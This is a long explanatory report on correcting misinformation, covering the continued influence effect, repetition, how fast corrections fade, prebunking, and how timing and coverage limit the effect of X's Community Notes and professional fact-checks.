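The influence that misinformation keeps after a correction is called the continued influence effect. The classic demonstration used a story about a warehouse fire. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published it in 1994 in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, after conference papers that included *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992). Participants read a series of short messages about the fire, as if following an investigation. An early message reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a storage closet near where the fire began. A later one reported that the closet had been empty.

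The participants then answered questions that required some inference, such as why the fire had produced so much smoke. Many of them still blamed the paint and the gas, even though they had accepted the correction and most could recall, when asked, that the closet had been empty.

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap. People following a story build a mental model in which each event explains the next, as the paint explains the smoke. If a correction removes the paint and puts nothing in its place, the smoke has no cause, and people tend to prefer a faulty explanation to none. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert tested a prediction of this idea, that discredited information has more influence when it supplies a cause than when the story merely mentions it. In the 1994 work, participants relied on the paint much less when a later message offered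 evidence of arson as another cause.

The other explanation is that after people learn a claim is false, both the claim and its correction stay in memory, and the claim may come to mind without the correction. If so, people who remember the correction should believe the falsehood less, and Swire-Thompson (2022) cites an experiment by Wahlheim, Alexander and Peske that found this. Participants' beliefs were also more accurate when the correction came with a reminder of the original falsehood.

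The two explanations are compatible. A correction should supply the true story if the problem is a gap, and someone should repeat the correction later if the problem is retrieval. Telling people that "Edward Crabtree" did not exist doesn't tell them who disarmed the gunman at Bondi Beach, so a correction should name Ahmed al-Ahmed. Some AI fakes make it harder to supply the true story. A checker can trace an old photograph to the event it really shows, but a generated clip shows no real event, and learning that a machine made it may not satisfy a viewer who wanted to know what happened.

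It is unclear how much influence misinformation keeps, on average, after a correction. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, or a d of about 0.1, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The 2017 meta-analysis put persistence far higher, at 0.75 to 1.06, and Simmons calculated 0.39 for science claims. Averages that differ by a factor of seven or more support Simmons's complaint. Some influence does remain, but its size depends heavily on the claim, the correction and the question researchers ask afterwards.

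It is clearer why falsehoods still influence people after a correction than how large that influence is. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview, and came from the source of the falsehood. Corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times before the correction, or when the correction came late.

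A newspaper is in the best position to undo its own mistake by retracting it. Sites like The Daily, which exist to deceive, will never retract their false stories, so the correction has to come from an outsider whom readers may not trust.

Reviews of the research also favour detailed corrections. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* concludes that refutations, which explain why information was wrong, work better than retractions, which only state that it was wrong, and that long refutations seem to work better than short ones. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also finds that debunking works best when it gives a detailed reason. Tone, placement and whether the correction appears to come from an algorithm or another user matter less.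 *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found in four experiments that layout adds little once a correction contains the necessary elements.

Short corrections from strangers do noticeably worse. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The corrections reduced belief slightly in Brazil and India, often by amounts that were not statistically significant, and the reductions in the United Kingdom were smaller and not significant. Systems that rely on one-line replies may therefore do little to change beliefs. Community notes are also short, but they cite sources and have a separate effect on how far people share a post, which depends more on timing than on belief.

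### Why repetition matters

Repetition tends to make people rate a statement as truer, even if it is false and nobody argues for it. This is called the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes repeated statements with new ones. Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d, after adjusting for a shortage of small studies with weak results. Knowing the relevant facts or being offered a reward for accuracy gives people little protection. However, repetition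 does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

One repetition had an effect of only 0.17 on belief in news headlines, less than half the 0.41 for ordinary statements such as trivia. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard. Political fact-checks had an effect of 0.29, so even 0.17 would mean that one repetition restores more than half of the belief that a fact-check removes. This comparison is loose because the two numbers come from different kinds of experiment. Porter and Wood found a much smaller exposure effect, which suggests that the comparison exaggerates the danger for real political claims.

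AI affects this process by making it easy to reword a claim. Ye and colleagues compared word-for-word repetition with repetition of the same meaning in different words and found no significant difference (0.36 for word-for-word repetition and 0.63 for reworded repetition, which had only 16 estimates). So a network that rewrites one claim in a hundred ways still gets the benefit of repetition, and the rewriting may make the copies harder for claim-matching software to recognise.

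But volume has diminishing returns. EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose most at the second encounter, and later encounters added only small amounts. Bulk publishing therefore does most of its harm by getting more people to see a claim a second time, rather than by showing it to the same people many more times. The Pravda network publishes many articles, but its sites have so few visitors that probably few human readers saw a claim there even twice.

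How people first encounter a statement matters more than anything that happens when they later judge it. When participants had to judge whether statements were true as they first read them, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10, compared with 0.47 for those who read passively. That protection seems to last only about two days. Telling people that a particular statement was false could reverse the effect, so that they later rated it as less true than statements they had never seen. Feedback worked best when people received it after reading the statements. A "false" label alone made no reliable difference, although that finding rests on only five estimates.

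This fits an earlier result on timing. MindBlog's *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021) summarises a study in which Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines from social media. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag before each headline, some during and some after. A week later, those who had seen the tags after the headlines were best at telling true from false. People may remember a verdict more easily after they have read the claim.

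A late correction therefore comes after more people have seen the falsehood, which the quantity R captures. It will also do less for each of them, since some will have seen the claim repeatedly and, as Walter and Tukachinsky found, delay itself makes corrections less effective. The calculation of belief repaired treats the lasting effect as fixed, so it overestimates the benefit of slow corrections.

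### How fast corrections fade

Porter and Wood found that most of the effects they measured were still present more than two weeks later, and for some years this was the encouraging finding on how long corrections last. A second large study, which Coppock and colleagues reported in 2023, appeared to support it. In that study, 66% of the initial effect of fact-checks remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

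Those figures were wrong. The errata on Coppock's website give 48.9% after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks. The second estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the errata withdraw the claim that effects are still detectable at that point. The original numbers came from an earlier version of the analysis, and the only statistical support for the two-week claim came from a copying error in the code. The team followed six issues for more than two weeks. The correction about whether Donald Trump had said "Good" to the separation of children from their parents kept almost all of its effect, while the other five no longer had a detectable effect. The 34.3% average therefore doesn't describe any of the six corrections well.

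The newest study's results are also discouraging. For *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) ran two experiments with 6,983 American adults. In the first, participants read claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had checked, about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley. They rated the claims immediately and again two weeks later. Their beliefs became more accurate at first, but most of the gain had disappeared after two weeks.

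The second experiment used two misleading claims, that Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. The researchers randomly varied how long they waited before asking people again, so they could trace how the effect declined over time. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect weakened after about five to seven days.

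Some participants also received accuracy reminders, short messages asking them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders did not repeat the fact-check, yet the correction's effect lasted for up to two weeks among people who received them. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) suggests that people do not necessarily forget the truth, but it stops being "top of mind". This is close to the retrieval explanation of continued influence, in which the correction is still in memory but something has to prompt people to recall it.

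The gap between corrected and uncorrected people can shrink, however, either because corrected people drift back towards the falsehood or because uncorrected people forget it and become more accurate. Only the first means that the correction failed. The success of reminders suggests that drifting back explains at least part of the shrinkage. If uncorrected people are also forgetting the falsehood, the shrinkage is less alarming than it looks, at least for claims that nobody repeats.

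If a correction removes about half of a false belief, and 48.9% of that gain survives a week, the effect after one week is roughly 24%. The uncertain estimate that 34.3% of the gain survives two weeks or more gives an effect of about 17%, and the true figure could be zero. In the earlier example of 200,000 believers and a reach of 10%, a lasting effect of 40% meant that 8,000 people gave up the story. At 24% the number is about 4,800, and at 17% about 3,400. These figures show only the order of magnitude, because the calculation treats a drop in average belief as a number of people changing their minds. On these numbers, raising the reach of a correction from 10% to 20% would achieve about as much as making its full effect survive the first week.

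Reminders take little effort to write, but they have to reach the people who saw the original correction. Fact-checking organisations seldom know who those people are, though platforms usually do. A chatbot might work better than a short message because it can answer a believer's particular objections. Researchers have tested how long the effect of such conversations lasts.

### Prebunking

Prebunking warns people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they meet it, whereas a correction comes after the claim has appeared. Researchers also call prebunking inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. Warning about a specific claim requires guessing what is coming, so in recent work researchers mostly teach people about techniques, such as invented experts or appeals to fear, in the hope that they will recognise them in claims that no one has yet checked.

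The evidence that teaching people to suspect manipulation works is mixed, partly because it may make them suspect everything. A useful test must show that people became better at telling true from false, not just that they believed less. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites one reanalysis of inoculation games that found players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. It also cites a study in which training against emotional language helped only when the researchers added a reminder about accuracy.

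Guo and colleagues built their own training from 214,646 claims in 51 languages, which 236 fact-checking organisations had checked between January 2019 and April 2024. The language model GPT-4o listed the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted them into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. Conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear tended to occur together in all 15 languages with enough claims to test.

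They then recruited 749 American adults for an experiment they had registered in advance. One group learned about the 13 groups of strategies, practised spotting them in three claims, and read a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. The other groups received parts of this briefing, a simple accuracy prompt, or nothing. Each person then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. All the false claims were AI-generated, so the experiment tested protection against the kind of falsehood that is now cheapest to make.

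The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average rating of true claims and of false ones. In the main result, the full briefing widened that gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims whose topic participants called unfamiliar, and 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same in every group, so the training did not cause the kind of harm that critics of prebunking fear.

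The gain on unfamiliar claims is the hopeful result, because nearly everyone is unfamiliar with a falsehood in its first hours. It is also less certain than the other results, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero and participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected what they called unfamiliar. Few participants visibly applied the strategies they were taught. Those who had the full briefing named one of them in 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% among those who had no briefing.

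The same briefing worked much better on a language model. Guo and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o-mini, which rated claims about events later than its training data while simulating American adults. Its discernment gap rose from 0.77 to 2.06 points. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, teaching the strategies without the reminder made discernment worse because the model rated true claims lower. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. The result suggests that a screening system might use such a briefing on new claims, but it gives no evidence about people.

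It is also unclear how long prebunking lasts. Participants in the experiment rated the claims straight after the briefing. Of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 also measured the effect immediately. Corrections lose about half their effect within a week, and people may not need a prebunking lesson until months after they receive it. Immediate measurements can't show whether the lesson lasts that long.

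## How late corrections arrive and how much spread they stop

A correction prevents the most harm while people are still sharing the falsehood, and on social media that period is short. Most measurements of how fast posts spread and how long corrections take come from X, because it publishes its Community Notes and their ratings and sells researchers minute-by-minute repost counts.

### How fast posts spread

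A post's spread curve shows the share of its eventual reposts or views it has received by each hour after posting, and its half-life is the time it takes to receive half of them. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, measured the curve for posts that had a proposed note but no visible one, so that notes could not distort it. These posts received about 50% of their reposts in the first five hours and 80% in the first 16. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, followed 237,677 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They found a half-life of 5.75 hours for posts without a visible note and 6.25 hours for posts with one. They counted reposts for only 36 hours, so the true half-lives are probably a little longer.

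*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) cites an estimate by Pfeffer and colleagues that the median post on X loses its information value within 80 minutes. But the posts in Chuai and colleagues' data typically had hundreds of reposts, so a half-life of five or six hours is the better guide to the falsehoods that notes deal with.

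The common belief that falsehoods spread faster than the truth comes largely from a 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They found that, among stories fact-checkers had examined, false ones reached more people than true ones, through longer chains of reposts. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021 and found no difference in the shape of the spread between true and false stories that had spread equally widely.

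The result also depends on who picks the stories. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2023 study of posts that X's own users had chosen to check. In that study, the misleading posts received about 37% fewer reposts than the others. Neither sample represents false posts in general.

### How long corrections take

Professional fact-checks take days. Wack and colleagues studied 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections, which other researchers had recorded on Twitter as they appeared. They started from the rumours instead of a fact-checkers' archive, so their sample included ones nobody had checked. They searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour and found them for 63 (47%). The median first fact-check came out four days after the rumour appeared and three days after its peak.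 For 32% of the checked rumours, it took more than a week. By the time the first fact-check appeared, about 79% of the posts about the typical rumour were already out.

The fact-checkers did not choose rumours by virality alone. They checked all nine rumours about improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting. Wack and colleagues attribute this to official figures being easier to check than a stranger's account of events at a polling station. The checked rumours accounted for 52% of all the posts, close to their share of the rumours.

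*The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for ISD by De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), found that community notes became visible a median of 15.6 hours after the post in the year to March 2025. Renault and colleagues found a median of 14.3 hours for 2023, so notes had not become faster.

Writing a note and getting it approved each take about half that time. For health-related notes, *Better with Experience* (2026) gives a median of 6.1 to 7.1 hours from the post to the first proposed note, depending on the type of post. Raters then took 6.4 to 7.3 hours to reach a verdict. AI note writers can shorten only the first stage, although one already proposes the first note on 60% of posts, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

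Notes can be slower still in a crisis. De la Fuente and colleagues sampled 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in autumn 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total. Only five (10%) got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours to appear. This figure is described in the study as an average in one place and a median in another, and with only five notes it is rough either way. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity got a note.

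Somebody usually spots a falsehood long before a note appears. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours, while notes took 24.29 hours on average. Nobody vets these replies, and many readers never open them, so they are a poor substitute for a note. But noticing a falsehood takes much less time than writing a sourced correction and getting it approved.

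### Why the published averages disagree

Published average delays for notes range from about 14 hours to 14 days, although nearly all come from the same public data. Much of the difference comes from whether a study reports the mean or the median. Chuai and colleagues report a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 61.4. If five notes take 4, 10, 18, 24 and 250 hours, the median is 18 hours, but the 250-hour note raises the mean to 61.2.

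Laprevotte found that the slowest tenth of notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 took at least 35.6 hours to appear. When Laprevotte replayed the ratings under a different publication rule, notes would have appeared only 0.9 hours earlier at the median but 9.3 hours earlier on average, because the rule released the slowest ones much sooner.

Studies also measure delay between different points. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reports an average of 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. It counts from when a note is submitted, not from when the post appears, until the note's publication is final. On X, a note's status can change for two weeks after someone writes it, so the 14-day average probably reflects that rule. Readers may have been able to see the notes for most of that time.

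The measured delay also depends on which notes are counted. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 26 hours for January 2021 to January 2025, which includes the programme's small pilot phase. Renault and colleagues left the pilot out. Their mean of 15.5 hours is close to their median, so their sample probably contains few very late notes.

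| Source | Period | What the clock measures | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wack and colleagues | Autumn 2022 | First post of a rumour to first fact-check | 4 days | |
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | Post to visible note | 14.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | Post to visible note | 18.1 hours | 61.4 hours |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024 to March 2025 | Post to visible note | 15.6 hours | |
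| Truong and colleagues | January 2021 to January 2025 | Post to visible note | | 26 hours |
| DDIA | Early 2025 | Submission of note to definite publication | | 14 days |

The median is the better description of a typical note, but neither average is enough to work out the remaining exposure.

### What a visible note does to sharing

Comparing posts with and without notes can't show a note's effect, because the two groups differ from the start. In Chuai and colleagues' data, posts with a visible note had a median of 432 reposts and the others had 258, but that doesn't mean notes increase sharing. An earlier study that compared final totals found no significant reduction in engagement after X introduced notes. Renault and colleagues attribute that result to the study's design, which did not follow each post before and after its note appeared.

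Three later studies did follow posts over time. Each estimated how a post would have spread without its note by comparing it with posts whose proposed notes never became visible.

X gives every proposed note a helpfulness score and normally displays the note if the score reaches 0.40. Renault and colleagues compared 575 posts whose notes scored between 0.40 and 0.43 with 711 posts whose notes scored between 0.37 and 0.40. Luck largely decides which side of the threshold such a note falls on, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. Visible notes cut later reposts by 49.1%. As a check, the researchers also paired posts whose reposts had grown almost identically until one received a note. Across 1,700 pairs, the noted posts received an average of 594 further reposts instead of the expected 1,250, a reduction of 52.4%.

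Chuai and colleagues matched each noted post with an un-noted one that had similar content and came from a similar account. They assigned the un-noted post an imaginary note at the same age and compared how reposts changed in the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the groups would have followed parallel paths without notes, as they did in the hours before the notes appeared. The estimated reduction in reposts was 38.6% in the first hour, 68.2% by the twelfth, and 62.0% overall. The published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), reports an overall reduction of 61.2% in a dataset of 237,180 posts. Most of those posts never had a visible note, and the preprint's estimate is based on a matched set of 40,968.

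Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each of 6,757 noted posts from March to June 2023 with a weighted blend of posts without notes. They chose each blend so that its views, likes, replies and reposts matched those of the noted post for up to 12 hours before the note appeared. This method, called synthetic control, does not require assuming that posts with and without notes would otherwise have followed parallel paths. After the note appeared, the noted posts received 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 21.9% fewer replies than their blends. As a check, the researchers treated the notes as if they had appeared an hour earlier and, as expected, found no effect in that hour.

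The 46% and 61% estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. For the same four months of 2023, Chuai and colleagues' method gives monthly reductions of 45.6% to 55.2%, close to Slaughter and colleagues' figure. The effect rose from about 25% in the first two months after the October 2022 launch to about 70% after 21 months. These data end in June 2024, before AI note writers joined the programme, so today's effect could be different.

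In all three studies, the comparison posts may have been less clearly false than the posts with visible notes, which could be why their own notes did not become visible. Slaughter and colleagues tested for this by using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and the results barely changed. Renault and colleagues add that X did not use notes to demote posts, so they attribute the drop to readers choosing not to share.

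Notes work somewhat better on pictures and videos than on plain text. Slaughter and colleagues found reductions of about 46% to 51% for posts with images or video and 38% for text-only posts. Notes that raised concerns about altered media were among those with the largest effects, which is encouraging for correcting AI-made images. These are associations, though, and posts with altered pictures may differ from other posts. Notes had less effect on posts from large accounts. In Chuai and colleagues' preprint, the reduction was 55.8% for accounts with many followers and 69.2% for those with few.

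Views fell by 13.5%, much less than reposts. But people who saw the post after the note was added also saw the note, so a view after the note does less harm than one before it.

### Authors who delete their posts

A visible note also makes the author more likely to delete the post. X's data show whether a post has been deleted but not when, so researchers look for a jump in deletions at a note score of 0.40, the threshold for a note to become visible. Renault and colleagues found that authors had deleted 15.8% of posts with notes just above the threshold and 8.6% of those with notes just below it. Chuai and colleagues' preprint reports that a visible note raises the odds of deletion by 103.4%. The final version, the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, reports 94.3%. If authors would otherwise delete about 10% of posts,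 doubling the odds raises the rate to about 18%.

The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a newer study of 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025, which found a smaller effect. Users were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when only contributors could see it. Among the deleted posts, those whose notes became public sooner were also deleted sooner. The smaller effect may reflect the later period or the different sample.

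Deleting a post stops all its further spread, but deletions add little to the total reduction in spread. By Renault and colleagues' figures, a visible note leads to about seven extra deletions per hundred posts. Even if those deletions were immediate, the cut in later reposts would rise only from 49% to about 53%. Deletion also removes the note, so someone who saw the falsehood can't return to the post and find it corrected.

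### How much of the spread notes prevent

For a post with a visible note, the share of reposts prevented is R × E, where R is the share of reposts still to come when the note appears and E is the fraction of those that the note prevents. Renault and colleagues estimate that notes cut total reposts by 16.3% to 20.8%. Dividing by the measured E of 49.1% gives an R of 33% to 42% for the typical note.

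| Notes studied | Cut in later reposts (E) | Cut in all reposts (R × E) | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | 49.1% | 16.3% to 20.8% | 33% to 42% |
| Chuai and colleagues, preprint | 62.0% | 15.3% | 25% |
| Slaughter and colleagues, all notes | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Same study, note after 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| Same study, note after 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
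| Same study, note after 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Same study, note after more than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The implied R for Renault and colleagues is higher than their spread curve suggests because notes don't all arrive at the average time. A post has received 80% of its reposts by 16 hours, so only about 20% should be still to come when a note arrives at the average delay of 15.5 hours. But if one note arrives after one hour and another after 30, the average delay is the same, while the share of reposts still to come is more than 80% for the first and less than 10% for the second. The average R for the two is therefore nearly half. Notes also tend to reach the most visible posts sooner.

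The other factor is coverage, C, which was 10% in the hurricane sample. Truong and colleagues cite a figure of 13.55% for all posts with at least one proposed note, and false posts for which nobody proposes a note would bring that down. At 10% coverage, Renault and colleagues' estimates give

**0.10 × 0.42 × 0.49 ≈ 2%**

of all reposts of false posts, or 1.6% with the lower value of R. Slaughter and colleagues' figures give 1.2%. If the noted posts would have spread twice as widely as the others, the 2% would become nearly 4%. For views, Slaughter and colleagues found a total reduction of 5.5% on noted posts, which comes to about half of one per cent at 10% coverage.

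Suppose now that every visible note appeared one hour after the post. The spread curve reaches 50% at five hours. If reposts came at a steady rate until then, a post would have received 10% of them after one hour. Sharing is usually fastest at the start, so the true figure is probably higher, and a smooth curve through both of Renault and colleagues' points (50% at five hours and 80% at 16) gives about 19%. R would then be between 81% and 90%, and the calculation becomes

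**0.10 × 0.81 to 0.90 × 0.49 ≈ 4% to 4.4%**

Cutting the delay to one hour would roughly double the amount of spread that notes prevent. Doubling coverage at today's speed would have about the same effect, and doing both would raise the share prevented to 8% or 9%.

This calculation assumes that early notes cut later sharing by the same proportion as today's notes. They probably cut it by more, since Chuai and colleagues found a reduction of 68.0% for notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post and 46.1% for those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours. With an E of 68%, one-hour notes at 10% coverage would prevent about 6% of reposts. In a similar simulation, Chuai and colleagues found that showing every visible note at the second hour would have cut total reposts of the noted posts by 53.1%, or about 5% of all reposts at 10% coverage.

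The calculation also assumes that notes can appear faster without reducing coverage or accuracy, which is harder to defend because raters need time to see a note and judge it. A one-hour delay is also shorter than any in Chuai and colleagues' sample, where the quickest note appeared 1.24 hours after its post and only 5.2% appeared within four hours.

The same formula gives an upper limit on how much spread professional fact-checks can prevent. In the 2022 midterms, rumours with a fact-check accounted for 52% of the posts, and about 21% of the spread remained when the typical fact-check appeared. If every fact-check had stopped its rumour completely, together they would have prevented about 11% of the posts. The real figure must be far lower, since the fact-checks were on websites rather than on the posts themselves. Wack and colleagues found 12,510 posts that linked to a fact-check, compared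 with more than a million other posts about the same rumours. Nobody has measured E for this kind of fact-check.

### What a late correction can still do

A late correction could still help people who have already seen a falsehood, but few of them see one. Wack and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 US election by Guess and colleagues, in which fewer than 3% of people exposed to an article containing misinformation also read the matching fact-check. If corrections remove about 24% of a false belief after one week, as the experiments on fading suggest, then reaching 3% of the people exposed would remove less than 1% of the false belief across the whole group.

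Partisanship further narrows the audience for fact-checks. Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about right-leaning rumours in 2022, while left-leaning users wrote 80% of the posts that fact-checked them. Many of these fact-checks therefore circulated among people who were unlikely to have believed the rumours.

A late note can even draw new attention to an old post. Slaughter and colleagues found that when a note took more than 47 hours to appear, later views rose by 13.6% and replies by 27.0%, although likes fell by 22.2%. Perhaps the note gives people a reason to look at the post and argue about it. The extra viewers see the correction, so the added attention probably does little harm.

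The best argument for publishing a note late is that false claims come back. Since Slaughter and colleagues collected their data, X has begun automatically attaching existing notes to other posts with the same image or link. Suppose a fake video spreads in two equal waves months apart, and its note appears two days into the first. The note prevents almost nothing in that wave. But if X attaches it to the copies as soon as the second wave starts, and it halves their sharing, it prevents about a quarter of the video's total spread. That is a larger reduction than the average note achieved on a single post in any of the three studies.

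This works only if the software recognises the copy, and it may not if someone has regenerated the video or reworded the claim.

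## What AI adds to professional fact-checking

Software can attach an existing verdict to new copies of a falsehood, but someone has to reach that verdict first, often a professional fact-checker. AI can reduce the time fact-checkers spend on each claim, so the same staff can publish more verdicts. It can also spread finished verdicts to more posts and languages. So far, it has been much better at spreading verdicts than at producing them.

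### The working day

Fact-checkers find claims by monitoring social media, broadcasts and political speeches, and by reading what the public sends them. They choose a few to check, based on whether evidence could settle them, how far they are spreading and how much harm they could do. Then they gather evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) draws on guidelines that the news agency AFP publishes for its checkers. These explain how to search for images, when to compare several independent sources and how to verify a quotation. The checker writes up the evidence and proposes a verdict, an editor tests both, and the organisation publishes the result on its website and social media accounts.

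Editors have legal reasons to be careful. Lawsuits affected 20.4% of organisations in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. The network, part of the American non-profit Poynter Institute, certifies fact-checkers who follow its code of principles, which requires them to document their sources in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

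Fact-checks took hours to appear for the Crabtree story and days for a typical election rumour. Those delays include the time before a checker noticed the claim or started work on it, so the checking itself takes less time.

Fact-checkers publish a small number of articles worldwide. Many organisations tag theirs with ClaimReview, a label that helps search engines recognise fact-checks. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, or roughly 250 a day, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate of 110,000 fact-checks a year. The 2025 count, which amounts to about 91,000 a year, fits that estimate because not every organisation uses the tag.

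Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, collected 302,288 checked claims from 250 organisations through Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool for published fact-checks. Removing duplicates left about 241,500.

### Fewer organisations and less money

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts in Ireland closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

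The number of fact-checking organisations has fallen a modest 6% from its peak, but many of those that remain are weak. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 38.3% of organisations had cut full-time staff in 2025, while 23.4% had added some. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 14.2% ran on less than $20,000 a year, and only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable. The share checking claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the shares for every other topic fell too. Even so, 62% of organisations reported a larger audience, mainly through short videos and other visual formats.

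Meta is the main reason for the financial trouble. In its fact-checking programme, which began in 2016, certified organisations rate suspicious posts and Meta then decides what to do, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations. Meta can show a post to fewer people, add context to it, and notify users who have already shared it.

These measures address the main weaknesses of a fact-check on a website, because the correction appears on the false post itself and the notification reaches people who have already seen the falsehood. During the 2022 midterms, by contrast, very few posts about the rumours linked to a fact-check.

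In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would end its US fact-checking programme and adopt community notes, presenting the change as a return to free expression. Meta began testing notes in March and shut the US programme three weeks later, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Nearly 160 projects worldwide, about a third of the total, had been taking part. In 2025 organisations in the network's survey still got an average of 34.3% of their revenue from the programme, and 37.7% of its participants got more than half their income from it.

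On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, where 14 organisations take part in its third-party fact-checking programme. The notes stay hidden during the test, and the fact-checkers carry on as before. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that Meta wrote that it would begin "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" at full launch. Meta gave no date for this. In November, Franco Piccato, who runs the Argentine organisation Chequeado, was still discussing the replacement of fact-checkers as a risk in CIVICUS Lens' *Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence* (2026). At the end of 2026 Meta pays no fact-checkers in the United States, still pays them elsewhere, and has told those in much of Latin America to expect the programme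 to end.

Critics of the change argue that notes can't simply replace fact-checkers' work. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, says in its *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026) that notes often rely on fact-checking. LatamChequea quotes an earlier opinion in which the board said that fact-checkers are among the sources note writers cite most, so cutting support for fact-checkers would leave note writers with fewer reliable pages to cite.

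The two systems also pick different posts. Indicator found that only 3% of the Instagram posts AFP's US bureau had recently debunked also carried a Community Note, Engadget reports. Notes may cover posts that AFP never looked at, but most of AFP's work no longer appears where Instagram users would see it.

In its June 2026 report on the United Kingdom, Full Fact says fact-checkers face political, legal and economic pressure while platform changes make reliable information less visible. Among other reforms, it asks the government to give accredited fact-checkers access to platform data. Without that access, monitoring depends on what staff happen to see and what readers send in.

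### Finding and choosing claims

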